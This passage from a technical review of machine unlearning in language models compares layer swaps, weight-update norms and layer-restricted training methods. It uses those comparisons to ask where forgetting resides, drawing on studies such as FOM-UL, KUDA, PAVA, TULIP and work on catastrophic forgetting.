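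The description "early" also needs some care because Sun and colleagues measured v at layer 17 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter model, so no later component could affect the score. For later layers, they measured how close the model's next-token predictions came to the tuned model's, and neurons again restored much more than heads. When they used predictions to score all components in an 8-billion-parameter model, the map looked almost the same, so the choice of score doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

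Within an MLP, the changes that mattered most were in the keys (the gate and up weights). Ranking neurons by the changes in their gate or up weights alone gave much the same list as using all their weights, but ranking by value vectors alone did much worse. This fits the finding that restoring value vectors did almost nothing in unlearned models. But the comparison is loose, because following a format instruction is a different kind of ability from knowing a birthplace.

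The neuron rankings rely mostly on the first-order gradient estimate described earlier. According to the supplement, Sun and colleagues ran exact neuron swaps only in a limited set of cases. For heads, the estimate and the exact swaps agreed on about two thirds of the top 20 at every model size. For neurons, agreement on the top 1,000 had fallen to 53% by the 8-billion-parameter model and was similar in the largest model. Chance agreement would be below 1%, so the estimate is still informative.

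Exact swaps of all the heads took 6 minutes in the smallest model and 52 in the largest, so researchers have little reason to use the shortcut for heads, and even less for whole layers.

The three studies located the important weights in the last quarter of the network for film facts, in layers 8 to 15 of 32 for identities, and in the early layers for format instructions. These results don't contradict each other. The film result covers only the last token, where recall happens, while the identity transplant changes the weights for every token and so includes anything the model adds while it processes the photograph. Following a format instruction doesn't require retrieving a fact. There is therefore no reason to expect all added knowledge, or forgetting, to depend on layers at the same depth.

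*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) extends transplants to reasoning. It selects spans of layers from a reasoning-trained model and tests whether they improve instruction-tuned models without further training. Because the receiving models have had their own fine-tuning, this is a harder test of whether the transplanted layers are still compatible with the rest of the model.

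### What carries over to forgetting

The methods used to study fine-tuning apply to unlearning more readily than the findings about where knowledge is located. Dynamic weight grafting could restore an unlearned model's original weights only while it processes "Marrant", or only at the final "in" of "Odile Marrant was born in". If either route was enough on its own in the original model, unlearning must have blocked both routes or blocked the answer at a point after they meet. If it blocked both routes, restoring either one should bring back "Tartu". If it blocked the answer after they meet, restoring the weights at "Marrant" alone should have little effect.

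The control for form also has an equivalent in unlearning. A researcher could use the same method to unlearn Marrant in one copy of the original model and a different novelist in another, then swap layers between the two copies. Both copies would have learned a general tendency to refuse questions about novelists, so a swap that changed only the answers about Marrant would point to weights specific to her.

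In Sun and colleagues' work, copying the weights of the middle heads restored little, which is also a reason not to assume that the late MLPs' own weights cause forgetting.

The locations are less likely to carry over because suppressing an answer may need a smaller change than adding one. To learn a film's co-star, a model must pick out one name from many, which takes about 10 bits of information per film if there are 1,000 equally likely names. To suppress the answer, it only has to recognise the question and make the usual answer less likely, or start with "I don't know", and it can do this without representing the answer. In the example from Lee and colleagues, a model trained to refuse still had about four fifths of the fact readable in its internal states.

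A small change of this kind could be anywhere between the point where the model retrieves the fact and the model's output. Even if the MLPs in layers 8 to 15 store where a person lives, unlearning could block the answer in layer 30. It could also change layers 8 to 15, since gradient ascent updates every weight that affects the answer. The experiments on added knowledge can't show which happens.

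TOFU offers a way to compare the effects of fine-tuning and unlearning on the same facts. Its facts about fictitious authors were added by fine-tuning, so there is a pretrained model without them, an original model fine-tuned on them, and an unlearned model that no longer answers questions about them. Swapping layers between the pretrained and original models would show which weights supply the facts, and swapping layers between the original and unlearned models would show which weights block them. If the same layers stood out in both comparisons, unlearning would probably have changed the weights that supply the facts, while different layers would make it more likely that unlearning had added a block elsewhere.

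## Why can the layers that changed most differ from the layers that matter?

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows which layers unlearning changed most, without any swaps or questions about Odile Marrant. However, the size of the change is a poor guide to where the forgetting is. The effect of restoring a layer depends on how far its weights moved, how sensitive the answer is to those weights, and whether they moved in a direction that affects the answer. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also tends to move weights by similar amounts whether they matter or not.

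### Four measures of change

The most common measure of an update norm is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all the weights in a matrix:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ Δw²)

The relative change is the norm of the difference between the original and unlearned matrices, divided by the norm of the original matrix. Dividing by √n instead, where n is the number of weights, gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per weight. Some studies average the absolute changes, which usually gives a similar ranking. Cosine similarity treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and compares their directions. It equals 1 if training multiplied every weight by the same positive factor.

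The table shows three made-up matrices. Unlearning multiplied every weight in the query matrix by 1.06. In the other two matrices, the change is at right angles to the original weights.

| Matrix | Weights | Original norm | Norm of change | Relative change | Change per weight | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4 million | 100 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.9998 |
| Attention output | 1 million | 50 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.9996 |
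| Attention query | 1 million | 20 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 1.0000 |

Four measures of change rank the MLP, query and attention output matrices in four different orders. The MLP matrix has the largest norm of change, the query matrix has the largest relative change, and the attention output matrix has the largest change per weight. The query matrix hasn't changed at all when measured by cosine.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 and Gemma models to stop producing toxic text (*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*). They used DPO, NPO and their own method, REPO, which trains the model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish its internal states for toxic text from those for harmless text. REPO altered the weights substantially more than DPO or NPO, measured by relative change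 in each layer. But for the 2,000 neurons most associated with toxicity, the cosine similarity between old and new key and value vectors stayed very close to 1 under all three methods. The MLP coefficients of those neurons still shifted noticeably, most of all under REPO.

The two measurements cover different sets of weights, but most of the difference would be hard to see in the cosine even if they covered the same ones. If a change is at right angles to the original weights and has relative size r, the cosine is about 1 − r²/2. A change of 1% gives 0.99995 and a change of 3% gives 0.99955, so a threefold difference between two methods appears only in the fourth decimal place. The cosine of 0.999 that Hong and colleagues found for the unembedding and normalization weights is therefore also less reassuring than it looks.

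Update norms also depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the model's output. In a gated MLP, you can double every weight in W_up and halve every weight in W_down without changing the output. If you do this to both the original and the unlearned model, every swap has the same effect as before, but the update norm of W_up doubles and that of W_down halves. Relative change, which is the update norm divided by the original norm, is unaffected by this rescaling but can still mislead. For example, if a matrix has large weights that respond only to a direction the residual stream never uses, those weights raise its original norm and make any change to the weights that matter look small.

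### What restoring a layer does, to first order

Let s be the score on the forget set, and let g be its gradient with respect to one layer's weights, computed in the unlearned model. The gradient has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the score rises as that weight increases. Restoring the layer moves its weights by −ΔW. If this is a small step, the change in score is roughly the sum of each weight's movement times its gradient:

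s(hybrid) − s(unlearned) ≈ −Σ Δw · g

This sum is an inner product, so it equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle φ between them:

s(hybrid) − s(unlearned) ≈ −‖ΔW‖ × ‖g‖ × cos φ

This cosine compares the weight change with the gradient, unlike the cosine in the table above, which compares old weights with new ones. If it is negative, unlearning moved the layer in a direction that lowers the score, and restoring the layer raises it. The shortcut that became less accurate for neurons in Sun and colleagues' larger models uses the same sum, starting from the base model and moving towards the tuned one.

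Suppose unlearning has changed layers 20 and 8 as follows.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of change | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Norm of gradient | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Cosine between change and gradient | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| Estimated gain from restoring | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Layer 20's weights changed four times as much as layer 8's, but restoring layer 8 has 20 times the effect. This is because the model's answer is ten times as sensitive to layer 8's weights, and the change in those weights is much closer to the direction that lowers the score.

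The estimated effect can't be larger than the norm of the change times the norm of the gradient, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. By this estimate, layer 20 could have gained at most 0.2. The norm of the change therefore helps set the limit, but the actual effect can be anywhere below it, and most directions in a large matrix have almost no effect. An attention matrix in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, so a random change to it would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 with the gradient.

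For an input vector of length 1, a change of norm 1 to this matrix moves the output by about 1/64 if the change is random noise spread over all the weights, but by 1 if the whole change responds to that one input. Unlearning could produce changes anywhere between these extremes, all with the same norm.

In their layer-reset study, Zhang, Bengio and Singer measured how far each layer of a digit classifier with three hidden layers had moved from its starting weights, using both the root-mean-square change and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure clearly tracked the damage from resetting a layer. They considered whether the first layer mattered most because it received larger gradients and moved further, but then the damage should have declined gradually across layers, and instead it dropped sharply after the first. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with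 Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes their results for convolutional networks more strongly, noting that the later layers tended to change a lot by both measures, yet the networks tolerated having those layers reset. In many other cases, a layer that tolerated resetting had barely moved, as expected, since undoing a tiny change rarely has much effect.

The norm does rank layers correctly in one simple case. Suppose unlearning takes a single small step of plain gradient descent to lower s. Each layer then changes by −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so its update norm is η‖g‖. This change points directly against the gradient, so restoring the layer raises s by about η‖g‖², and the layer with the largest norm also has the largest effect. Real unlearning takes many steps, during which the gradient changes, and it seldom uses plain gradient descent. Part of each step also usually goes toward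 preserving performance on the retain set.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The gradient is the slope at the unlearned model, and restoring a layer may move the weights far enough for the slope to change. Suppose unlearning has reduced the log-odds of "Tartu" to −6, a probability of about 0.0025, and restoring a layer adds 8. The probability rises to 0.88. But the gradient of the probability is so small at the starting point that the first-order estimate of the gain is only 0.02. Scoring in log-odds removes this particular error, which is another reason to prefer a continuous score like log-odds.

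Changing the score doesn't help with a neuron that unlearning has switched off. In an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero, such a neuron has a coefficient of zero and passes no gradient to its keys. The estimated effect of restoring those keys is therefore zero, although actually restoring them might switch the neuron back on. The gradient for its value vector is also zero, but that estimate is right, because restoring a value vector does nothing while its coefficient is zero. The smooth functions in gated MLPs rarely give an exact zero, but a nearly closed gate causes much the same problem.

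The estimate also ignores interactions between layers, because it adds up their separate effects. As the two-layer example showed, the gains from restoring single layers can add up to far more or far less than the gain from restoring them together, so the total can be wrong even if the estimate for each layer is perfect.

Transplanting an unlearned layer into the original model changes the score by about Σ Δw · g, with g computed in the original model. The weight change and its norm are the same as for a restoration, but the gradient may be very different. When restorations and transplants rank the layers' importance differently, as in the two-layer example, no ranking by norm can match both.

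Averaging the gradient at several points between the unlearned and restored weights would account for how the gradient changes along the way. For whole layers, though, running the actual swap takes about the same amount of compute and needs no approximation.

### Why Adam evens out the changes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Apart from a small constant ε in the denominator and a correction for the first few steps, each update is

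step = η × m / √v

If a weight's gradients all become 100 times larger, both m and √v grow by a factor of 100 and the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimizer, notes this and adds that the learning rate η roughly limits the size of each step. *GQA-μP* (2026) takes the typical size of m/√v to be about 1, while *AdaMuon* (2025) uses an empirical root-mean-square value of about 0.2. *Dion* (2025) describes this average as approximately constant.

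A matrix with n weights therefore moves by about 0.2 × η × √n per step, which doesn't depend on the forget set or the sensitivity of the answer. In LLaMA2-7B, the attention matrices in one layer have about 67 million weights and the MLP matrices about 135 million. If Adam moves every weight by the same amount, the MLP's update norm will be 1.4 times that of attention because the MLP has more weights.

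If two layers are the same size but the gradients of the score are 100 times larger in the first, one step of plain gradient descent gives the first layer an update norm 100 times larger, and restoring that layer has 10,000 times the effect on the score. After one idealized step of Adam, in which every weight moves by exactly the learning rate η, the two norms are equal. Restoring the first layer still has 100 times the effect, so in this case the norms don't show which layer matters more.

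In practice, Adam only tends to even out update sizes. According to *Dissecting Adam* (2017), the sign of the gradient sets the direction of each update, and the gradient's variance relative to its size determines how large the update is. Weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way take nearly full steps, while weights with noisy gradients take smaller ones. Steps are also smaller when gradients are so small that ε is no longer negligible.

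The differences can also grow over a long run. After 1,000 steps, a weight that always moved in the same direction is 1,000 step lengths from where it started, while one that moved back and forth at random is typically only about 32 (√1,000) away. An update norm therefore retains some information about which layers received a consistent push, which might come from the forget set, the retain set, or a general drift in style.

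An optimizer of this kind seems to have produced the nearly equal average changes across matrix types in the LessWrong post on compression.

Differences in learning rate also make norms hard to compare between models. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports peak learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ across three unlearning benchmarks, whereas Llama3-8B's ordinary training used 3 × 10⁻⁴. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained REPO with a higher learning rate than they used for DPO and NPO: twice as high for GPT-2 Small, five times for GPT-2 Medium, and five to ten times for Gemma. They attribute REPO's larger weight changes to its design, but with an Adam-type optimizer the learning rates alone could produce differences of about this size.

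### Measured changes in unlearned models

In the models that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues studied, relative change was generally larger in later layers than in earlier ones for all three methods. It rose most steeply for REPO, whose classifier uses the output of the final layer. But relative change would also rise if the original weights were smaller in later layers, and nobody restored any layers in these models to see which ones brought the toxic text back. The pattern alone therefore doesn't establish that forgetting happens late in the network.

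Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same trend with a very different method in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the TOFU forget set alone, then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model, which had been trained on all the TOFU authors. These changes grew from the first layers to the last in the attention matrices they plotted.

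They also measured how sensitive each weight is to the two kinds of data, using the ratio

|g_forget| / (|g_forget| + |g_retain|)

where the two gradients come from the losses on the forget set and the retain set. A ratio near 1 means that the weight matters much more for the forget set, and a ratio near 0 means the reverse. Such extreme values were more common in the first and last layers than in the middle. The first layers, where the weights changed least, therefore stand out by this measure. The ratio can be misleading, though, because two tiny gradients can also give a value near 1.

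Cai and colleagues then compared different ways of reducing the subtracted changes. The scores in the table measure how readily the model reproduces the true answers when the task is to forget 10% of the authors. They should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| What they subtracted | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| The full change | 0.046 | 0.114 |
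| The full change without its smallest entries | 0.049 | 0.136 |
| Each entry multiplied by its gradient ratio | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| Half of every entry | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| Retain model, for comparison | 0.059 | 0.746 |

Leaving out the smallest entries (apparently half of them) barely weakened the forgetting, so size mattered somewhat. But the large entries also did nearly all of the damage to the retain set. The size of a change didn't distinguish weights that made the model forget the chosen authors from weights that made it forget everyone else.

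Halving every entry uses no information about individual weights, yet it balances these two scores about as well as using gradients does. Most of the large improvement from using gradients therefore seems to come from subtracting less overall. Gradients did help on TOFU's statistical test of similarity to the retain model, where the score was −1.1, compared with −2.8 for halving (0 is best).

### Seventeen attention heads

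An exploratory forum study from 2026 seems to show that the largest weight changes are not always in the components that matter most. It used a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. This model answered 3 of 36 test questions safely, while the model it came from answered 30 safely. Replacing the outputs of 17 attention heads with those of the earlier model raised the number to 27, a recovery fraction of 0.89. The rank correlation between how much fine-tuning had changed a component and how much that component affected the advice was −0.167, so the components that changed most had, if anything, slightly less effect.

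The study patched activations rather than weights, which changes what the result means. The fine-tuning reportedly trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the MLP's output matrix. If so, no attention head's weights changed, and copying the earlier model's weights into those 17 heads would leave the model identical, with a recovery fraction of 0. The heads' update norm of zero would therefore correctly predict that swapping their weights has no effect.

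The heads behaved differently because the adapter had altered the residual stream they read. Replacing their outputs also undid the effects of changes in the layers below, as patching any activation does. The 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28, may just carry the altered signal towards the output. The study suggests instead that fine-tuning rearranged existing mechanisms rather than creating a compact new one. That may be correct, but the low correlation isn't enough to establish it.

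The study also tested only the 200 components with the largest weight changes, out of 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices, so the correlation can cover at most those 200. Leaving out components that changed little narrows the range of weight changes, which tends to weaken any correlation. Even if all 200 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.30 to −0.03.

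It is also unclear how any heads were selected. If the adapter covered all 28 layers, the MLP slices would have filled all 200 places. Heads could qualify only if the adapter covered fewer than 25 layers, leaving some places for components that hadn't changed, or if it also altered attention weights. If it did alter attention weights, the heads' own weights might explain some of the repair. Restoring the weights of the 17 heads, and separately those of the MLP output matrices, would settle the question.

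The results also call for caution because the patch's effect wasn't purely medical. It raised the model's preference for safe answers on a multiple-choice medical test by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But it also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set. Another language model judged the written answers without knowing which version had produced them. The study used one random seed. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B gave a weaker repair, raising the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the earlier model.

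### What norms are good for

If the norm of a layer's weight change is exactly zero, swapping that layer's weights can't change the answer, whatever activation patching shows there. This makes norms very useful for studying methods that train only part of a network. For example, subtracting the original model's weights from those of a model unlearned with the early version of RMU would reveal the three layers that this version trained.

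The method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose is another example. It computes the gradient of the forgetting loss for each module, such as an attention head or an MLP, ranks the modules by the Frobenius norm of that gradient, and trains only the top 10%, 5% or 1%. Anyone with the original and unlearned models could recover the exact list of trained modules without knowing the method or what the model was supposed to forget. The list would show where the method changed the model, which isn't necessarily where the original model stored the knowledge.

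Norms are easy to compute even when every layer has changed, because they require no test questions and no runs of the model. They also don't depend on the choice of score. An outside auditor who has two releases of an open model, but doesn't know what the developer removed between them, can still use norms to see whether the changes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. To use swaps, the auditor needs some idea of what to ask the model.

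The size of weight changes sometimes broadly agrees with the results of swaps. In Sun and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, relative change was larger in the MLPs than in attention, especially in the gate matrices. Their weight swaps also pointed more to MLP neurons than to attention heads. They say this agreement is consistent with their conclusion, but that the size of the changes is not itself a causal test.

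The total distance between the original and unlearned models may also help predict how easily the unlearned model relearns what it lost. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearned models further from the original were harder to retrain, but their own results fit this only in part. After they retrained unlearned versions of GPT-2 Medium on ten toxic examples, toxicity on a separate set of prompts rose by 0.09 for REPO, 0.13 for DPO and 0.15 for NPO. For Gemma, the increases were 0.04 for REPO, 0.06 for DPO and only 0.02 for NPO, but NPO had removed so little of Gemma's toxicity that there was little to relearn.

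## Do experiments that train or freeze chosen layers agree with the swaps?

These experiments agree only partly with the swaps. Several studies make a model forget by training only a few of its layers, but their results differ on which depth works best. In another study, which concerned accidental forgetting rather than unlearning, freezing some weights during training prevented much of the forgetting, but trying to repair similar weights afterwards reversed almost none of it.

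Swapping layers tests which changes matter in a finished unlearned model, whereas training only some layers tests where forgetting can be produced. The two methods can produce superficially similar models.

| Procedure | Weights in the chosen layers | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the layers | original | from a run that also changed the chosen layers |
| Freeze the layers during unlearning | original | from a run that could not change the chosen layers |
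| Transplant the layers | from a run that also changed the others | original |
| Train only these layers | from a run that changed nothing else | original |

Freezing a layer during unlearning resembles restoring it afterward, and training only that layer resembles transplanting it. The results can still differ because the trainable layers adapt to the other layers during training. In the two-layer example where both changes are needed, restoring layer A gives a recovery fraction of 0.94, so A looks essential. But if A is frozen during unlearning, training can keep lowering the probability of "Tartu" by changing B. The probability may well reach 0.10 that way, which would make A look dispensable.

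Training only some layers also guarantees the results of some later swaps. If training changed only layer 12, restoring layer 12 gives back the original model, so the recovery fraction is 1. This result doesn't show where unlearning would have made its changes if it had trained the whole network.

### Late layers work best in FOM-UL

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose layers before training starts. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer ℓ the score

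Sig(ℓ) = ‖∇L_forget‖ / (‖∇L_retain‖ + ε)

The two norms are the sizes of the layer's gradients for the forget-set and retain-set losses, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer scores highly if small changes to its weights affect the forget set much more than the retain set. FOM-UL computes the scores once, in the original model, and trains the highest-scoring layers. Training combines gradient difference with a term that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, FOM-UL adds the layer with the next-highest score and trains again.

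To measure forgetting, Ranjan and colleagues give the model the start of a forget-set text and compare its continuation with the true one using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They report this on a scale from 0 to 10, so the original model's 5.80 means 58% overlap. The retain score measures the same kind of overlap for answers to retain-set questions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers.

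| Trained layers | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Two late layers | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Four middle-to-late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight, mostly middle-to-late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Twelve, from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |

When FOM-UL set the number of layers automatically, the forget score fell to 1.24. Training one late layer therefore produced about three quarters of the full drop. Training the four early layers lowered the score much less and did far more damage than training the four middle-to-late layers.

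As with KUnBR, this shows that the trained layers can block an answer, but not that they stored it. The loss depends on the probabilities of particular words, and a late layer can lower those directly because it is close to the output. Changing an early layer is likely to disturb many other answers too, because it feeds every layer after it. KUnBR's block comparison used a different training procedure and found hardly any forgetting from blocks near the output, so late layers don't always have the advantage.

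The exact figures also need some caution. The original Llama model has the same four scores on all four datasets, even though these include Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Separate measurements seem very unlikely to agree to two decimal places. It is also unclear which weights FOM-UL trains inside a chosen layer. For Llama-2-7B, Ranjan and colleagues count 7 million trained weights, which is less than half of one attention matrix in that model.

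### Early and middle MLPs work best in KUDA and PAVA

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, start from causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and arrive at a different depth. They add noise to a prompt's token vectors until the model loses the right answer, then restore one component's clean activations at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. In their layer comparison, MLP effects dominate in layers 3 to 9 and attention effects in layers 14 to 20.

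KUDA trains only the MLP output matrices of four neighbouring layers, here 6 to 9. Its forgetting loss pushes the residual stream after layer 9 away from the original model's on forget-set texts, and a second loss keeps it close to the original's on retain-set texts. KUDA also removes from each update the directions that would most affect the retain-set texts.

Training layers with strong MLP effects gave a much better balance between forgetting and general ability than training layers with strong attention effects. But training layers 3 to 6, which had the highest tracing scores, removed little of the target knowledge and badly damaged the model. Layers 10 to 12 could also have high scores, and training them could also cause severe damage. Training middle and deep sets of layers, such as 12 to 15 and 21 to 24, did not remove the knowledge.

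The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because KUDA applies its loss at the last trained layer. Moving the trained layers from 6–9 to 21–24 also moves the loss from layer 9 to layer 24. By those later layers, the model may have already formed much of the answer, and the chosen MLPs can change only what they add.

KUDA also shows why producing forgetting differs from locating it. Hong and colleagues found that restoring the value vectors, which are held in the MLP output matrices, made almost no difference. Yet KUDA changed only value vectors and cut Zephyr-7B-beta's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.8% to 29.9% (guessing gives 25%). The model's score on general exam questions fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Value vectors can therefore carry forgetting, even if DPO and gradient difference worked mostly through other parts of the model.

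*Where Identity Lives* confines unlearning in a similar way. Its method, PAVA, ranks the MLP layers by causal tracing and trains adapters only in the top quarter, which in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is layers 7 to 13 of 28. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a correct fact about the person, as judged by another language model. Every row after the first uses NPO and no retain set.

| Trained weights | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
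|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Whole language model | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| MLPs with the highest tracing scores | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| MLPs with middling scores | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| MLPs with the lowest scores | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Random MLPs | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention layers around their tracing peak | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Training only the top-ranked MLPs with NPO improved both scores compared with training the whole language model. The gain in forgetting is uncertain because the forget-set figures seem to come from about 50 questions, so 10 points is only five questions. The collapse after training random or low-ranked MLPs is much too large to be chance. It shows that the top-ranked layers tolerate this kind of training unusually well, but not that they alone hold the facts. PAVA also excludes layers 0 and 1 from its top set. If the random and low-ranked sets could include them, training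 those two layers may explain part of the collapse.

The same paper's transplant experiment, which added identities to a model, also pointed to early and middle MLPs. This is the closest agreement so far between a weight swap and layer-restricted unlearning. But the swap located changes made by learning rather than unlearning, and nobody has transplanted weights from the model that NPO trained without freezing any layers.

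Training more layers doesn't always help. Ranjan and colleagues prove that adding trainable layers can never worsen the best available small step, but real training may not find that step. When Fang and colleagues also trained the attention matrices that set what information each token passes on, Zephyr forgot less, with its accuracy on the biology questions rising from 29.9% to 41.4%, and its general score fell from 57.1% to 33.1%. The same change improved forgetting by about one point in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but lowered their general ability by 9 and 23 points, respectively. In PAVA's full version, which also trains the model to keep describing visible details such as clothing, doubling the trained layers from 7 to 14 raised forget-set accuracy from 36% to 44%. A poor result from a set of layers can therefore reflect the training settings as much as the choice of layers.

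### Why the depths conflict

An even earlier layer works best in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands. Wang and colleagues found the features that responded most to a collection of texts on hacking, then added multiples of those features' directions to the residual stream while Gemma-2-2B-it answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

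The experiment changed activations at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of 26, using the top 10, 50 and 100 features at each, and left the weights unchanged. Layer 3 gave the largest average drop in accuracy, and the drop shrank with depth. A disturbance at layer 3 passes through 23 more layers, so it has more opportunity to grow than one at layer 23. The layer comparison also measured accuracy only on the cybersecurity questions. The largest drop could therefore mark the layer where a disturbance does the most general damage, rather than the layer that matters most for cybersecurity knowledge.

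So FOM-UL favours late layers, KUDA layers 6 to 9, PAVA layers 7 to 13, and the autoencoder study layer 3. The studies used different models and different knowledge, but three differences in design probably matter more:

- **Where the loss applies.** FOM-UL lowers the probability of words at the output, which a late layer can do directly. KUDA disturbs a state inside the network, and this works best if later layers still need that state to produce the answer.
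- **What counts as success.** The autoencoder study chose its layer by the loss of target knowledge alone. KUDA and PAVA also required the model to keep its other abilities, which rules out layers where training damages everything.
- **How the question refers to the person.** Because names and photographs engaged MLPs at different depths in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAVA trains a separate band for each kind of question.

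There may be no single best depth for unlearning, even within one model and one type of question. Kim and colleagues found that words become the model's top prediction at widely varying depths, and they built an unlearning method, TULIP, on this finding. For each word to be forgotten, TULIP uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which that word stays the top prediction. It then trains the layers up to that point to stop the hidden state from pointing towards the word.

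TOFU's statistical test compares the unlearned model with the retain model and gives a p-value, where higher is better. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, TULIP scored 0.89 and RMU, which uses one layer for everything, scored 0.14. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were much closer, at 0.42 and 0.39. TULIP and RMU also use different losses, so layer choice alone doesn't explain the larger gap. Still, if "Tartu" forms at layer 14 and another novelist's birthplace at layer 22, averaging over both can give a best layer that suits neither.

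### Freezing prevents forgetting that restoration cannot undo

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) compare preventing catastrophic forgetting during training with repairing it afterwards. Catastrophic forgetting is the accidental loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. For example, they trained language models on Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. Because this forgetting was unintended, the locations they found may not apply to unlearning, but their comparison of methods is still useful.

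Han and colleagues freeze one group of weights, repeat the training, and compute the group's causal share:

causal share = 1 − (forgetting with the group frozen) / (forgetting in normal training)

They contrast this with measures of drift, such as how far weights moved. They think earlier studies placed catastrophic forgetting in different parts of the model (early attention, lower layers and MLPs) largely because those studies relied on drift. In their own measurements, Adam evened out the changes, so that groups of weights with very different gradient sizes moved by amounts within a factor of ten of one another.

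Han and colleagues traced most of the forgetting they could localize to the output embeddings, the rows of the unembedding matrix. They froze the output embedding entries with the smallest typical gradients. In five models, this removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing input embeddings with similarly small gradients had almost no effect. In a sixth, smaller model, training at the usual rate caused such a general collapse that freezing did not help.

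In their explanation, training on Korean repeatedly lowers the scores of English words that rarely or never occur in the new text, and almost never raises them. Each gradient is tiny, but they all point in the same direction, so Adam turns them into nearly full-sized steps.

The next table compares freezing with a repair made after training, which removed some or all of the movement shared by the rows for absent words. The repaired entries weren't exactly the ones that had been frozen, but freezing whole rows for rare words worked about as well as freezing those entries.

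| Model | Forgetting prevented by freezing | Most forgetting reversed by later repair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | 0.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | 2.5% |

In a separate test with 1% older text in the training data, Han and colleagues reset whole rows to their original values. These full resets made the forgetting worse, and the harm grew as training went on. Recovery fell from −12.3% at the first checkpoint to −68.7% at the last.

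They attribute the failure to compensation. Removing the rows' shared movement hardly changed the amount of forgetting, while removing the rest of their movement multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.4. Some of the change in these rows was therefore protecting old abilities from the effects of other changes. A full reset removes this protection along with the harm, whereas freezing prevents the harm, so no protection is needed.

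Unlearning could easily produce the same pattern. Because gradient difference also trains on the retain set, some weight changes probably repair damage done by others. A layer could then start the forgetting and still have a low recovery fraction, because the other layers have adjusted to it. A researcher could test this by repeating the unlearning with that layer frozen and comparing the result with that of restoring the layer. This takes a full training run for each layer, whereas restoring a layer only requires copying its original weights.

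Unlearning is less likely to act on the output embeddings themselves. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, freezing all the output embeddings reduced forgetting by at most 2.7%. Freezing the MLPs reduced it by 28% and 40%, but also slowed learning by about 4% to 6%. Unlearning an English-language model on English text is closer to this case than to training on Korean.

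### Does tracing show where to edit?

KUDA and PAVA use causal tracing to decide where to train. Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already questioned that step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question, such as "Riga" instead of "Tartu". They found that a fact's tracing scores don't reliably predict which layer gives the most successful edit.

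KUDA's results support them, since the layers with the highest tracing scores were among the worst to train. Fang and colleagues therefore start from the middle of the ten highest-scoring layers and move deeper until they find a suitable window. *Where Identity Lives* cites the 2023 finding and adds two tests of the weights in response. One is the transplant, and the other compares the weights that matter for questions about identity with those that matter for questions about visible details such as hair colour. These two sets of weights overlapped least in the language model's MLPs, so training there should do the least harm to vision.

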